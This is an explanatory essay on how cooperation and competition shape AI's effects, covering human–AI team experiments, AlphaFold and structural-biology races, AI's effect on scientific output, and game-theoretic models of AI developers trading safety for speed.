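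The gains also depend on whom a company compares itself with. If all ten companies' models improve by the same amount, none of the ten gets ahead of the others in the race to patent a drug, but all of them gain on companies outside the group. Patients may benefit too, if better models lead to better or cheaper drugs. Setting a joint price, by contrast, takes money directly from customers. A small company with no data to trade could still find it harder to compete.

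### When people work with AI

People and an AI system working toward exactly the same goal can still do worse together than one of them would alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023.

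On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall against the better of the two was 0.23 standard deviations, which is small but statistically significant. The losses came in tasks that involved a decision, such as judging whether a hotel review was fake. In one such experiment, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent.

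A person working with an AI can do worse than the AI alone by overruling it more often when it is right than when it is wrong. For example, say the AI judges 100 reviews and gets 73 right. If the person reverses ten of its answers, and seven of those ten were correct, the pair loses seven right answers and gains three, which leaves 69.

Across the experiments, people and AI working together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. When people identified birds in photographs, they were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. People who are good at a task are probably also better at noticing when the AI is wrong.

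Results were significantly better for creating something, such as a text or an image, than for making decisions. But only about one in ten results came from creation tasks, and those results alone could not rule out a gain of zero.

These findings describe an earlier generation of AI. The search for studies ended seven months after the release of ChatGPT, and many of the experiments used programs that could only classify. Newer models are better at most of these tasks, so a person's corrections may now do harm in more decisions. But people also use AI much more for writing and design now, where the early results were better.

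A later reanalysis suggests that part of the loss came from how researchers designed the experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reexamined the 74 papers that reported the 106 experiments and found that most gave people little chance to learn. Many never told participants whether their answers were right, so they couldn't find out when to trust the AI. When the AI explained its advice, people and AI together did better than either alone in studies that gave this feedback, and worse than the better of the two in studies that didn't. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and people need to find out that some of those answers are wrong before they learn to doubt them. The comparison is between different studies, though, and the paper calls for experiments that vary the feedback directly.

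### Product ideas and advertisements

Two field experiments published in 2025 tested language models on creative work. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, studied 776 professionals developing new product ideas at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company. It randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, and with or without an assistant based on GPT-4. Each pair had one research specialist and one commercial specialist. Expert judges rated the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

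| Quality compared with one person without AI | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| One person | – | +0.37 standard deviations |
| Two people | +0.24 standard deviations | +0.39 standard deviations |

If the ratings follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.37 standard deviations would lift an average proposal above about 64 per cent of those by people working alone without AI. One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it, and finished about 16 per cent sooner than one person without it. Adding a human partner raised ratings by 0.24 standard deviations without AI, but by only 0.02 with it.

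Pairs may still be worth paying for, because pairs with AI were the most likely to produce a proposal in the top tenth. A company that will develop only its few best ideas should care more about top proposals than about the average. The AI also led both researchers and commercial staff to produce more balanced proposals. Without it, researchers tended to suggest technical ideas and commercial staff tended to suggest commercial ones.

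Ju and Aral's *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) compared pairs of people with pairs of one person and one AI agent. In the March 2025 version, 2,310 participants made 11,138 advertisements for a think tank in a shared online workspace, where an agent could send messages and edit text and images as a human partner could. People paired with an agent each produced 60 per cent more advertisements than people paired with another person. Since a human pair has two workers, one person with an agent made about eight advertisements for every ten that a human pair made.

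People working with an AI agent wrote better text, while pairs of people made better images. Ju and Aral then ran the advertisements online, where people saw them about five million times. Better text and better images each drew more clicks, so the two advantages roughly cancelled out and the two kinds of team performed about equally well overall.

Neither experiment included an AI working alone. They show that a person may do more with AI than without it, but they can't show whether the person improved on what the AI would have produced alone. The older combinations did badly on that comparison. Procter & Gamble's staff also worked together to sell more than other companies, so their collaboration served a competitive purpose.

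In all of these experiments the people and the AI had the same goal, yet the results ranged from clear gains to clear losses. The kind of task and how they divided it explain much more of that range than the shared goal can. In the advertising experiment, a firm could probably have done better than both kinds of team by letting the agent help with the text and leaving the images to people.

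## Does AI serve science better when researchers share or when they race?

Scientists publish their results for anyone to use, but they also compete to publish them first. AI can help with both. Protein structure prediction is the best-documented case because it includes a contest, an open release and a restricted release.

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026). Biologists have published about 130,000 different structures this way since the 1970s. They know the amino-acid sequences of hundreds of millions of proteins, so a program that could predict shape from sequence would save a great deal of work.

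### A contest with a common test

Since 1994, teams working on such programs have competed every two years in CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. Experimenters give the organisers the sequences of proteins whose structures they have not yet published. The teams submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental results. The teams can't adjust their programs to fit those results because they submit their predictions before seeing them.

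The main score runs from 0 to 100. Assessors calculate the share of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their correct positions, then average the four shares (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). A prediction with shares of 60, 85, 95 and 100 per cent would score 85.

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold won the CASP protein structure prediction contest in 2018. Its successor, AlphaFold 2, reached a median score of about 92 out of 100 in 2020, which *AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025) describes as comparable to the accuracy of experiments.

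The teams were rivals, but they depended on work that others had shared. AlphaFold was trained on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimental structures, and most journals have required biologists to deposit their structures there since 1999. CASP teams also describe their methods to one another after each round. David Baker's group at the University of Washington drew on DeepMind's 2020 presentation to build its own program, RoseTTAFold. The two groups published their papers and code on the same day in July 2021.

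It is hard to tell how much the CASP contest sped up progress in predicting protein structures. It had run for 24 years before AlphaFold first won, so a common test and recognition for doing well were not enough by themselves. DeepMind also had computing power and engineers that few university groups could match.

### What the open release changed

DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute then built a free database that grew to more than 200 million predicted structures. Hill and Stein used this sudden release to measure how the predictions affected later research.

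NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* summarizes a study that compared two groups of proteins in a catalogue of 570,000. About 8 per cent already had an experimental structure, so AlphaFold added little new information about them. For the rest, it supplied structures that experiments had not determined. After AlphaFold's release, basic research on the second group grew by 16 to 25 per cent relative to the first, and the gap had passed 35 per cent by 2024.

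These figures are relative, so they don't show how much extra research there was. If papers on the second group rose from 100 to 110 while papers on the first fell from 100 to 90, the relative gain would be 22 per cent with no increase in the total. The shift towards little-studied proteins is informative whether or not the total rose. New papers about those proteins were much more likely to cite AlphaFold, which supports the view that the predictions caused the shift.

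Hill and Stein found no similar rise in early drug research, which they measured by counting published tests of whether small molecules bind to a protein. The results were noisy, and drug companies keep many such tests private. Biologists may also need to learn what a protein does before anyone tries to design a drug for it.

AlphaFold did not replace experiments. The number of new experimental structures barely changed, and biologists used the predictions as starting models when interpreting their own data. Hill and Stein warn that continuing to do as many experiments may not be the best use of money, since experts may prefer to continue the work they trained for.

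Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted experimental structures at a rate 45 to 49 per cent higher than a baseline of other structural biology research. Their structures also tended to be more novel, but lower in resolution. Papers that built on AlphaFold 2 were twice as likely to be cited in a clinical article, but the researchers themselves saw no such increase. Their overall publication rate rose by only 2.5 per cent.

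The increase of 45 to 49 per cent is compatible with Hill and Stein's finding that the total stayed flat. Researchers planning to solve more structures may have been more likely to adopt AlphaFold, or other researchers may have solved fewer. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers on their earlier records, but matching can't account for plans that don't appear in those records.

Innovation Growth Lab carried out the study with support from Google DeepMind, and states that it kept full control of the methods, analysis and report. Google DeepMind (2025) describes the result as an increase that researchers "see" when they use AlphaFold 2, which suggests that the tool caused the increase, but the study measured an association.

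Neither study separates the benefit of having AlphaFold 2 from the benefit of sharing it, since nobody could observe the same years with the program kept private. But Ampudia Vicente and Richardson count almost 2 million researchers who have worked on papers linked directly or indirectly to it. One company could not have followed up so many questions, so much of the gain probably depended on the open release.

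### AlphaFold 3 and the models that copied it

DeepMind was more restrictive with AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to DNA and to drug-like molecules. *Nature* published the paper in May 2024 without the code. Scientists could use the model through a website that limited daily predictions and barred commercial use. DeepMind wanted to balance scientists' access against the interests of Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that designs drugs. More than 1,000 people signed a letter of protest. In November 2024 DeepMind released the code for non-commercial use and let academics request the trained model.

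Other teams were already trying to match AlphaFold 3 by rebuilding it from the published description. The start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September 2024, and researchers at MIT released Boltz-1 in November under a licence that allows commercial use. OpenFold3 came from the same effort, and five drug companies later trained it on their private structures.

Several teams therefore paid to train much the same model, which a full release would have made largely unnecessary. In return, users got models they could modify and use commercially. It is hard to estimate how much of this spending the restriction caused, because the rivals might have built improved versions anyway. They would probably have had to spend more if DeepMind had also kept its methods secret, or if the training data had not been public.

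### How races affect scientists' work

Structural biologists have long raced to solve the same protein's structure by experiment. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) measured how this competition affects the quality of the biologists' work. Their study is evidence about scientists, not about AI, and its data end in 2018, before AlphaFold 2.

A scientist working out a protein's structure has to balance careful work against publishing before a rival. Suppose a careful structure is worth 10 to her if she publishes first, a hasty one is worth 8, and coming second is worth 4. Suppose also that hurrying guarantees first place, while taking care means losing to any rival working on the same protein. If the chance of a rival is *p*, taking care is worth 10 − 6*p* on average, so she does better by hurrying when *p* is more than one in three. Important proteins attract more rivals, so we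 would expect them to get the hastiest work.

To test this, Hill and Stein estimated how promising each project looked before it began. They used facts a scientist would already know, such as the type of protein, the organism it comes from and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how highly the structure's paper would rank for citations in its first three years. The predictions explain only about 18 per cent of the variation in actual rankings, but scientists choosing a project can't foresee its citations precisely either.

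Structural biology also has unusually objective measures of quality. Hill and Stein combined the level of detail in the X-ray data, the model's fit to data the scientist set aside, and the number of amino acids at implausible angles. They compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th.

| Difference between high-potential and low-potential projects | University and company laboratories | Compared with groups less concerned with priority |
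|---|---|---|
| Chance of a race with another team | 3.8 percentage points higher, from about 6% | – |
| Time from collecting data to depositing the structure | 2.5 months shorter | over 4 months shorter |
| Quality | 0.7 standard deviations lower | 0.4 standard deviations lower |

The difficulty of important proteins seems to explain little of the quality gap, since controlling for a protein's size and complexity reduced the gap by only about 10 per cent. The gap also remained when Hill and Stein compared each senior scientist's important projects with their other projects, so it doesn't just reflect careless scientists choosing important proteins.

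Hill and Stein's best answer to the objection is in the last column of the table. Structural-genomics groups are publicly funded teams that aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. Only 19 per cent of their structures appear in a journal, compared with 83 per cent of other laboratories' structures, so they have less reason to race. They spent slightly longer on high-potential proteins, while other laboratories spent less time on them. The quality of the groups' work fell by about 0.26 standard deviations as potential rose, but it fell by 0.4 more in other laboratories. Hill and Stein regard that extra 0.4 as a cautious estimate of the effect of competition.

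A difference of 0.4 standard deviations is about 0.2 ångströms of resolution, enough to turn a 2.2-ångström structure into a 2.4-ångström one. A rule of thumb for drug design requires 2.5 ångströms or better, and about 35 per cent of the structures from university and company laboratories missed it. A small loss of quality could therefore make some structures too coarse for designing a drug, though they might still show how the protein works.

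Hill and Stein also ran an experiment with 309 structural biologists. Those told that a rival was probably working on the same project expected to finish in 11 months, while those told that nobody else was working on it expected to take 17. The first group also scored 3.4 per cent lower on the checks they planned to do. Most other fields showed a similar pattern, although only about 8 per cent of the researchers contacted in the wider survey completed it. Respondents were also describing what they would do, which may differ from what they do in a real race.

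Speed also has benefits, because other scientists can start using a rough structure sooner. But improving a structure usually means repeating the whole experiment. In one of Hill and Stein's examples, a rushed structure takes six months and a good one takes a year. If one team rushes and a second then does the job properly, they spend a total of 18 months on what one careful team could have done in 12.

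Later teams eventually made up about three-quarters of the lost quality by repeating the experiments. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost $2.3 to $6.6 billion since 1971, assuming $120,000 per structure. Varying the assumed cost per structure widens the range to $1.5 to $8.8 billion. The estimate doesn't count any benefit to other scientists from having the rough version early.

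Publishing first brings a limited reward. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that winning teams received more attention, but losing teams were only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish. A field could therefore reduce the rush to publish by giving more credit to careful work that comes second.

### More papers, but on what?

If AI saves a scientist two months, she could spend them on extra checks or another paper. Two large studies suggest that scientists who use AI publish more.

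Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models*, examined about two million papers posted online before peer review. They estimated from the wording of the abstracts which authors had started writing with a language model. After adopting one, authors posted about a third more papers in an archive for physics, mathematics and computer science, and over half more in archives for biology and social science.

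They also found that good writing had become a weaker signal of good research. Complex language went with a better chance of journal publication among papers written without AI, but a worse chance among those written with it. Editors and reviewers therefore have the same trouble judging quality as employers whose applicants all send polished cover letters. Scientists who write awkward English had some of the largest increases in output, which is a benefit if the language was holding them back and not the quality of their research.

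Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, studied 41 million natural science papers published over several decades, so the AI they counted includes methods much older than language models. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations. But AI-assisted research covered a 4.6 per cent narrower range of topics, and scientists following up the same work engaged with each other 22 per cent less.

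When scientists move to the topics where AI helps them most, their field can narrow even if nobody wants it to. Suppose 100 scientists are spread evenly over ten topics, and AI doubles a scientist's output in the two topics that have plenty of data. If ten scientists move from each of four other topics to those two, all 40 publish more, but nobody is left working on the four topics they came from. Scientists in this example have a reason to move to the topics with more data whether or not they are competing for jobs.

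Neither study isolates the effect of competition, because each compares scientists who use AI with scientists who don't, and all of them need publications for jobs and grants. Ambitious scientists may also adopt AI earlier, which would inflate the differences in output. To measure the effect of competition, researchers would need to give the same AI tools to scientists with different incentives, such as those in ordinary laboratories and those in structural-genomics groups, and compare the number and quality of their results.

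AlphaFold 2 seems to have broadened research instead, since biologists turned to proteins that had received less attention. One explanation is that its database covered almost every known protein, so researchers no longer had to choose proteins with experimental data. Whether AI narrows science may depend on which work it makes easier, as well as on how scientists compete.

### Rival hypotheses and cooperating agents

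Competition can also be a tool within a shared project. *Towards an AI Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's AI co-scientist, a group of agents built on the company's Gemini model. Some agents propose hypotheses, some criticise them, and another runs a tournament in which pairs of hypotheses compete. For the strongest hypotheses, the model simulates a debate before it picks a winner.

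The tournament uses Elo ratings, as in chess. A hypothesis rated 200 points above its opponent should win about 76 per cent of the time, so it gains few points for winning and loses many for losing. Other agents then improve or combine the hypotheses with the highest ratings. All the hypotheses address the same research goal, so no scientist is worse off when a hypothesis loses.

Ratings rose as the system used more computing time, and on difficult science questions with known answers, higher-rated answers were more often correct. Laboratory tests of some of its proposals, including possible treatments for leukaemia, also gave encouraging results. But these tests covered the whole system, so they don't show what the tournament added. Measuring that would require giving the same computing time to a version that chose hypotheses another way, and having outside experts judge both without knowing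 which was which.

A study of drug design offers a fairer comparison, but between cooperation and independent work rather than cooperation and competition. Thomas, Bou and De Fabritiis (2025), in *Test-Time Training Scaling Laws for Chemical Exploration in Drug Design*, trained agents that write molecules as strings of text. Each of four tasks had two to four hidden target drugs that acted on the same part of the body but had different structures. An agent earned more reward the closer its molecule came to the nearest target.

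Each task's score was the product of the best similarities achieved for each target, so the agents had to find all the targets to do well. With two targets, similarities of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.18, while similarities of 0.6 and 0.6 give 0.36. Out of a possible total of 4 over the four tasks, one agent scored about 1.6 and 128 independent agents scored about 3.5. Giving one agent a larger budget helped much less, because the agent stopped looking for other targets once it found one.

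Thomas and colleagues then tested cooperative strategies with teams of four agents. Some strategies let agents share a memory of good molecules, and others rewarded them for behaving differently from their team-mates. Ideally, each agent would have specialised in a different target. None of the strategies did significantly better than four independent agents with the same budget.

Several strategies made the molecules more varied but usually lowered the score. Thomas and colleagues suspect that the agents pushed one another away before any of them had found a promising area. Agents gain little by spreading out if that sends some of them to areas with no good molecules.

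Cooperation could still help in drug design despite this result. The study ran each strategy only five times per task with four agents, so it could have missed a modest gain. Its agents searched for known drugs by similarity, whereas chemists have to find molecules that work in the body. The study also had no clearly competitive condition. One of the better strategies, though called cooperative, subtracted the group's average reward from each agent's own, which rewards an agent for beating its team-mates.

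### Who discovered the enzyme system?

A dispute in September 2026 shows how sharing and racing can conflict when an AI company does its own research. On 23 September, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found an unusual biological system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, about 950 agents searched more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. After 21 hours, they had a promising candidate, an enzyme gene next to a pattern of repeating DNA sequences.

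The pattern resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists use to edit genes. But Anthropic has not established what the new system does or shown that it can edit genes, and the work has not gone through peer review. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results interesting but preliminary.

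Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had studied the same system for four years but had not yet published its findings. He called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding", according to Scripps News. He and his colleagues had used Claude for the past three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key findings with it. He is concerned that Anthropic may have trained later models on this information, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

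Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biology team had no access to those transcripts. It accepts that earlier research had identified the enzyme, but claims credit for recognising the repeating sequences beside the gene and what they might mean. Mestre says his group made that discovery more than a year earlier.

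The two accounts are partly compatible, because Mestre's group could have found the system first and Claude could still have found it independently, just as two laboratories often solve the same protein. No public evidence shows that Anthropic used his work. Dated drafts could show when his group found the system, but only an outside check of Anthropic's training data and access records could test whether the information reached the model.

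The drug companies that trained joint models took elaborate precautions to keep their data from one another. A scientist who pastes a draft into a chatbot usually relies on the supplier's promise to protect it, and the supplier may now be working on the same problem. Even if Anthropic kept its promise, scientists who fear that their AI supplier will publish first have a reason to share less with it or rush their own papers.

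## Why might competition between developers reduce safety investment?

Structural biologists who thought they had a rival planned to finish sooner and check their work less. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also compete to be first. If they respond similarly, they may cut their safety investment, meaning the money, staff, computing power and time they spend reducing harm from their systems. A rushed AI system could injure people who never chose to use it, whereas a rushed protein structure mostly wastes other scientists' time.

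The argument that competition reduces safety investment has four premises: safety work slows a developer down, being first brings far greater rewards than being second, a disaster would hurt every developer no matter who caused it, and a developer that slows down can't make its rivals do the same. If all four are true, each developer gains by cutting safety to move faster, and they end up in much the same order but with more dangerous systems. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote while working at OpenAI, makes this argument and discusses many of the objections to it.

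### The premises and the objections to them

Safety work slows development because the people and computers used to test one system could otherwise be used to build the next. A developer may also have to limit a product, for example by capping a self-driving car's speed, or give up a profitable one, such as a facial recognition system that threatens civil liberties.

But safety can also help sell a product. Customers avoid cars with bad brakes, and a company that wants to keep its customers for years needs to protect its reputation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that safety spending is hard to separate from product quality, so fierce competition should lead AI companies to invest heavily in preventing many kinds of accident.

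Competition encourages safety only if customers can judge how safe a product is. Askell and colleagues doubt that they can, since even developers struggle to explain what a neural network does. Customers also have little reason to pay extra to protect strangers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concludes that companies neglect research on rare catastrophes, even though they work hard to prevent everyday failures. Competition could therefore increase spending on everyday safety while reducing spending on preventing catastrophes.

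The first company benefits from patents and secrets, customers who would find it hard to switch, and early access to scarce chips, data and researchers. But latecomers can learn what customers want, wait until the regulations are clear, and copy the leader's research, as the teams that rebuilt AlphaFold 3 did. Askell and colleagues cite research suggesting that latecomers often do better, and they accept that their argument requires the first company to have at least a moderate advantage. The argument still applies if the race never ends, because developers have reason to hurry as long as staying ahead benefits them.

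Liability and reputational damage usually make an accident more expensive for the company that caused it than for its competitors. Drug companies also race to market, but they still run clinical trials. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulators, courts and customers have made selling unsafe drugs too costly. But a company can't pay more than it has. If a developer worth $100 billion causes $1 trillion of damage, it loses at most a tenth of that amount, so it has too little reason to prevent the disaster. A large enough disaster might also destroy the courts that would hold the developer liable.

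Rules can slow all developers at once, which no developer can do alone. If a law requires every developer to run the same tests, each loses some time without falling behind its rivals. Askell and colleagues warn that regulators may not understand the technology well enough to write good rules, and that companies can move to another country.

Companies also have motives other than profit, and many of their employees care about the harm their products might do. Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit to study a bad case, but they warn that treating companies this way could help make the assumption true.

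### When caution pays

Suppose two developers each choose to be careful or hasty, with the payoffs below.

| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A 8, B 8 | A 2, B 10 |
| **A is hasty** | A 10, B 2 | A 4, B 4 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, so A should be hasty however much it trusts B.

Now suppose that fines and lost customers cost a hasty developer 3 if its rival is careful, but only 1 if both are hasty, because customers then have no safer product to buy. Haste then earns A 7 against a careful rival and 3 against a hasty one. If A thinks B will be careful with probability *p*, caution is worth 8*p* + 2(1 − *p*) and haste is worth 7*p* + 3(1 − *p*). Caution is better when *p* is more than one half, so A's choice now depends on how much it trusts B to be careful.

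Askell and colleagues identify five things that make developers more likely to cooperate on safety. One is trust, and the other four correspond to the payoffs in the table: a large gain when both are careful, a small loss for a careful developer whose rival is hasty, a small gain from exploiting a careful rival, and a large loss when both are hasty. Real developers deal with each other repeatedly, so they can build trust over time. But a developer may find it hard to tell how careful its rival has been.

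*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a prisoner's dilemma. AGI is a system that can do a wide range of intellectual work at or above human level. The paper argues that supporters of racing overestimate what the winner would gain, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. In the table, a smaller prize would lower the 10, and if it fell below 8, haste would no longer always be the better choice.

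### One winner and one chance of disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model of a race between teams to build the first powerful AI, which many later researchers extended. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ (mu), and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causes a disaster.

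For example, a team with capability 1.5 and safety 0.9 scores 0.6. It loses to a team with capability 1.2 and safety 0.4, which scores 0.8 and then has a 60 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the hostility between teams. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and if *e* is 0, it doesn't mind who wins.

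In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, where *s* is the safety level, so the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. The cut also raises the chance of disaster by ε if the team wins. Each of *n* equal teams wins with probability 1/*n*, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. With five fully hostile teams and µ = 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60 per cent.

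Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks when µ is 2.

| Teams and hostility | Capabilities unknown | Each team knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
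| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The risk from competition increases with the number of teams, the hostility between them, and how much they know about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate. When all capabilities are public, a leader with a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

More teams can also reduce the risk when µ is high, meaning that capability matters much more than cutting corners. If teams know only their own capability, only weak teams cut corners, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. At µ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five.

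Hostility between developers is easier to change than technology, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adapts their model to companies and notes that a company may prefer a rival's success to a disaster that damages the whole economy. If the winner had promised to share extremely large profits, the losers would be better off, which has much the same effect as lower hostility.

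### More firms and the same resources

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, chance determines each team's capability. In a newer model from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Investing in speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while investing in safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI.

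If more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more on speed and less on safety. Speed brings any firm its benefits sooner, but it also gives a firm with rivals a better chance of taking the prize from them. In the bidding contest, total spending likewise rose from 50 with two firms to 90 with ten. If an industry had 100 to spend and put the rest into safety, its safety spending would fall from 50 to 10.

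When more than a certain number of firms are competing, they race to build AGI even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them. Suppose success is worth 100 to the winner, a disaster costs every firm 60 whether it raced or not, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. Even a firm certain to win would expect −12 (0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 60). But a firm that stays out while others race still bears the risk of disaster, so it expects −42 (−0.7 × 60). If joining gives it a one-in-three chance of winning, it expects −32 (10 − 42). It is therefore better off joining unless its entry raises the risk of disaster above about 81 per cent.

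This could help explain why some heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe while investing billions in AI. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita says that these companies may support regulation because limits that apply to everyone would relieve the pressure to keep up with rivals. A company could also have less admirable reasons, such as wanting rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

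In this model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it also lowers the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives. Each firm still expects to gain from AGI, so it has reason to spend some of the extra resources on safety to protect that gain. When there are so many firms that AGI's expected value turns negative, extra resources increase the risk. Firms then race mainly because others do, so they probably spend more of the extra resources on keeping up.

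Limiting developers' access to computing power could therefore make a concentrated industry less safe and a crowded one safer. A government can't use the model's cutoff to determine which kind of industry it has, because the answer depends on the size of the prize and the harm a disaster would cause, and nobody has measured either well.

### Cheaper computing power

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) studied the price of computing power in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. In their model, developers buy computing power and use it to improve either performance or safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning but can make the system harder to keep safe.

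Whether cheaper computing power raises or lowers safety depends on three numbers. Alpha measures how quickly safety improves with computing power, beta measures how quickly performance improves with it, and theta measures how much harder safety gets as performance rises. When two developers are identical, cheaper computing power lowers safety if theta is greater than alpha divided by beta, and raises it if theta is smaller.

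Suppose alpha and beta are both 0.5, so the dividing line is a theta of 1, and a developer has a 90 per cent chance of causing no disaster, or odds of 9 to 1. If the developer quadruples the computing power it uses for each purpose, the odds are multiplied by 4 to the power of (alpha − theta × beta). They rise to about 12.7 to 1 (a 93 per cent chance) if theta is 0.5, but fall to about 6.4 to 1 (86 per cent) if theta is 1.5.

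A low theta corresponds to the objection that safety helps sell products. Jensen and colleagues point out that few people would buy a self-driving car that wasn't both capable and safe. A high theta describes systems whose new abilities create new dangers. The researchers had some evidence of how performance grows with computing power but much less evidence about safety, so their model can't show whether theta for real AI is above or below the threshold.

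They also considered subsidised computing power for just one developer. A large enough subsidy can bring the chance of disaster close to zero, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can spend more on safety. A small subsidy can increase the risk by intensifying the race. Even helping a somewhat more cautious developer often reduces safety, so a government that gives modest support to a careful company could do harm.

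### Racing and pacing over time

Developers in these models choose once, but real ones can watch their rivals and change speed. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can do this at any time. Each firm's speed ranges from 0, a complete pause, to 1, full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than 1.

A disaster can happen whenever the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety knowledge can handle, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard rate is the chance of a disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Even after a pause, existing systems remain dangerous until safety knowledge catches up with them. A firm is pacing when it deliberately holds back its capabilities so that safety can keep up.

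Two hypothetical firms have equal capabilities, exactly at the level that safety knowledge can handle. At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate *a* per year, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at a rate *b*. If both race, each firm's profit grows at *a* − *b*. Each firm discounts future profit at a rate *r*. For simplicity, the hazard rate is a constant *h* whenever capability is ahead of safety.

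Profits that start at 1 and shrink in value at a net rate *k* are worth 1/*k* in total. If both firms race, each firm is worth 1/(*r* − *a* + *b* + *h*). If both pace, their profits grow more slowly but they face no hazard, so each is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(*a* − *b*)).

If *r* is 0.3, *a* − *b* is 0.2 and *g* is 0.5, pacing is worth 5 times a firm's current annual profit. Racing is worth 6.67 times annual profit if *h* is 0.05, but only 4 times if *h* is 0.15. Both firms therefore prefer racing together at the lower hazard and pacing together at the higher one.

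These figures compare what the firms earn if they act alike, but each firm's choice also depends on how its rival responds. Suppose *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.3. If both firms slow to half speed, each loses half of its 0.2 growth rate, or 0.1 a year. If only one slows, it loses half of 0.5, or 0.25 a year, because its rival keeps taking its customers. These two losses are Fudenberg and Koh's cutoffs for the hazard rate.

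| Hazard rate in this example | What the firms can settle on |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Racing |
| 0.1 to 0.25 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 0.25 | Pacing, since racing for ever is no longer an equilibrium |

At a hazard rate of 0.15, both firms would be better off pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race should race too, so whether they pace depends on what each expects of the other. This result assumes that firms respond only to current capabilities and safety. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that respond to everything that has happened so far. Each firm can then threaten to race for ever if the other speeds up, and this threat can sustain pacing as long as both firms prefer pacing to racing.

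Faster safety research makes pacing more likely because firms don't have to slow down as much. If *g* were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would fall to 0.04 and 0.1. Firms with a hazard rate of 0.15 could then no longer settle into permanent racing. But if capabilities are already far ahead of safety, even firms that would otherwise pace may keep racing, because safety would take too long to catch up.

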